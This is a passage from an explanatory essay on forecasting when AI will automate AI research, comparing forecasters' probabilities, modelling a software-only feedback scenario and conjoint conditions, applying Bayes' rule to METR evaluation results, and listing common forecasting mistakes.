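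Those dates are about 13 years apart, but they are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns a single profession, while Erdil's seems to cover far more. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that by automating remote work he meant "literally everything", which he then expected in about 30 years. Under a definition like that, a few jobs that are hard to automate could delay Erdil's date for years without affecting the AI Futures Project's.

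| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, March 2026 | AI research needs no people by the end of 2026 | about 10% |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | a bit below 30% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
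| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |

Cotra gave her figure on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that full automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026. The second row comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which raised its estimate from around 15%. Both estimates came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues gave as their main reason for moving their dates.

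The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo were answering the same question. Erdil traced most of their disagreement to the chance of a *software-only singularity*. In that scenario, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. This feedback continues through many tenfold improvements before it fades, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and put Kokotajlo's figure at over 50%.

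They therefore disagree at the fourth step, about how much a feature of the work should change the rate. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives evidence about whether the loop has started but much less about how far it would run, and Erdil thinks the current evidence cannot support high confidence.

A simplified calculation tests whether this point alone could produce the gap. Suppose strong feedback, if it comes, always brings the milestone before 2029. Without it, suppose the chance of reaching the milestone by then is 5% and rises evenly from 2029 to 2040, ending at the level that makes Erdil's median 2040 if strong feedback has a 15% chance. The calculation treats his two milestones as one, though they are probably distinct.

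| Chance of strong feedback | Chance of the milestone before 2029 | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19% | 2040 |
| 30% | 34% | 2036 |
| 45% | 48% | 2030 |
| 55% | 57% | before 2029 |

Changing one input reproduces both men's probabilities of arrival by 2029. The median arrival date exaggerates their disagreement, because it moves by more than a decade while the 2029 probability only triples. When a forecast has a fast path and a slow one, the chance of arrival by a stated year is a much better summary than the median.

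### Conditions that must all hold

The fifth step needs more care when any of several things could delay the milestone. Suppose that replacing the best AI researchers by a certain year requires that AI learns research judgement, that enough chips arrive, and that no government or company imposes a long pause. Suppose also that each condition has a 70% chance of being met, a figure invented to show the method.

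| How the conditions relate | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 34% |
| A shared cause links them weakly | 43% |
| A shared cause links them strongly | 53% |
| They hold or fail together | 70% |
| AI with research judgement makes a pause likelier | 29% |

With the weak link, each condition has a 90% chance in the favourable half of possible futures and a 50% chance in the other half. With the strong link, the chances are 100% and 40%. Continued investment could make a future favourable for several conditions at once, since it pays for both chips and research. In the last row, the chance of avoiding a pause is 60% if AI acquires research judgement and about 93% if it does not, so the overall chance is still 70%.

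The same three estimates are therefore consistent with any forecast from 29% to 70%. Multiplying them as if they were independent usually gives too low a figure, unless meeting one condition makes another less likely. Adding conditions also lowers the result, as it did for the bridge with ten spans, so a long enough list can make any forecast look absurd. Each condition's probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

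Research judgement is the best candidate for the slowest part. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies have improved their models' coding and mathematics with *reinforcement learning*, a training method that rewards successful attempts. This method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

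Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organisation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met its standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

The evidence from METR's evaluation task fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's extrapolation, in which AI's research judgement reaches the required level in the second half of 2027. It does not refute the extrapolation, because the models could improve quickly from here. But a count of zero gives no trend to extend, so nobody can yet use the task to predict when AI's judgement will reach that level. If judgement does lag, the whole milestone will be reached only when judgement is good enough, however fast AI gets at coding.

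### Evidence that would change the forecast

Evidence helps us choose between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so he presumably expects those things too. If they happen, neither man will have much reason to change his mind.

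METR's test of AI-designed evaluations could separate them better. Suppose its staff find many of the designs useful by mid-2027. Say that this has a 60% chance if strong feedback is coming and a 20% chance if it is not (invented figures again). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives these results:

| Starting chance of strong feedback | If staff find many designs useful | If they do not |
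|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 8% |
| 55% | 79% | 38% |

In the earlier two-path calculation, for someone who starts at 15%, a good result moves the even-chance date from 2040 to about 2034. For someone who starts at 55%, a bad result moves it from before 2029 to about 2033. Writing down the percentages in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to make the mistake of shifting a trend forecast later "because projects always run late." Someone is making it if they cite overruns but cannot name the builder whose promise needs correcting. In January 2026, extrapolating from the historical doubling time gave October 2027 for a 40-hour horizon. Multiplying the wait by 1.20, the median overrun for rail projects, would have moved that to February 2028. METR's update came in November 2026, almost a year before the original forecast date, so the correction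 would have made the error four months larger.

Double correction is visible when the same reason appears at two places in the chain of sources, or when nobody can say what the original date was. It can also make a forecast too early. For example, Anthropic's pace has doubled, and METR attributes most of the increase to AI. A forecaster who extends that pace and then multiplies by 1.7 for help from AI gets 3.4 times the old rate and counts the same help twice. The forecaster should adjust the recent trend only for further growth in AI's contribution.

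Forecasters who argue from famous projects that finished early, or from famous missed predictions about AI, list examples without giving the number of attempts. Asking how many such projects or predictions there were in total usually settles whether the list can support a percentage.

Signs that a benchmark is saturating appear before it stops being useful. The best models solve most of the hardest tasks, the confidence interval widens (it was 5.3–66 hours for Opus 4.6), and small changes in the choice of tasks move the score a great deal. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, on large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a roughly 90% horizon of only hours or days. Someone who uses the longest of these figures to judge the milestone will declare it reached while AI still fails at ordinary work. Forecasters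 can avoid this by choosing in advance a second test that is closer to the job itself, such as Epoch AI's comparison with its own employees.
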